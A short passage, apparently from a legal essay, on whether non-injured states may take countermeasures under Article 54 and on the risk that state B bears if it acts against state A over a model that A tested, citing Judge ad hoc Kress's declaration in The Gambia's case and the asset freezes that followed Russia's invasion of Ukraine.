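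The law is less clear about whether State F could join in. Article 54 leaves open whether states that are not themselves injured may do more than take lawful measures. Kress (2022) noted in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress* that this question did not come before the ICJ in The Gambia's case. Many governments froze Russian state assets after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but they have not agreed on the legal basis.

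B also takes countermeasures at its own risk. If a court later finds that A tested M carefully and reacted in reasonable time, then A committed no breach and B's countermeasure was unlawful. Under a duty of care, B would have to guess what was in files it had not seen, so it would do better to start with lawful pressure and offer A arbitration.
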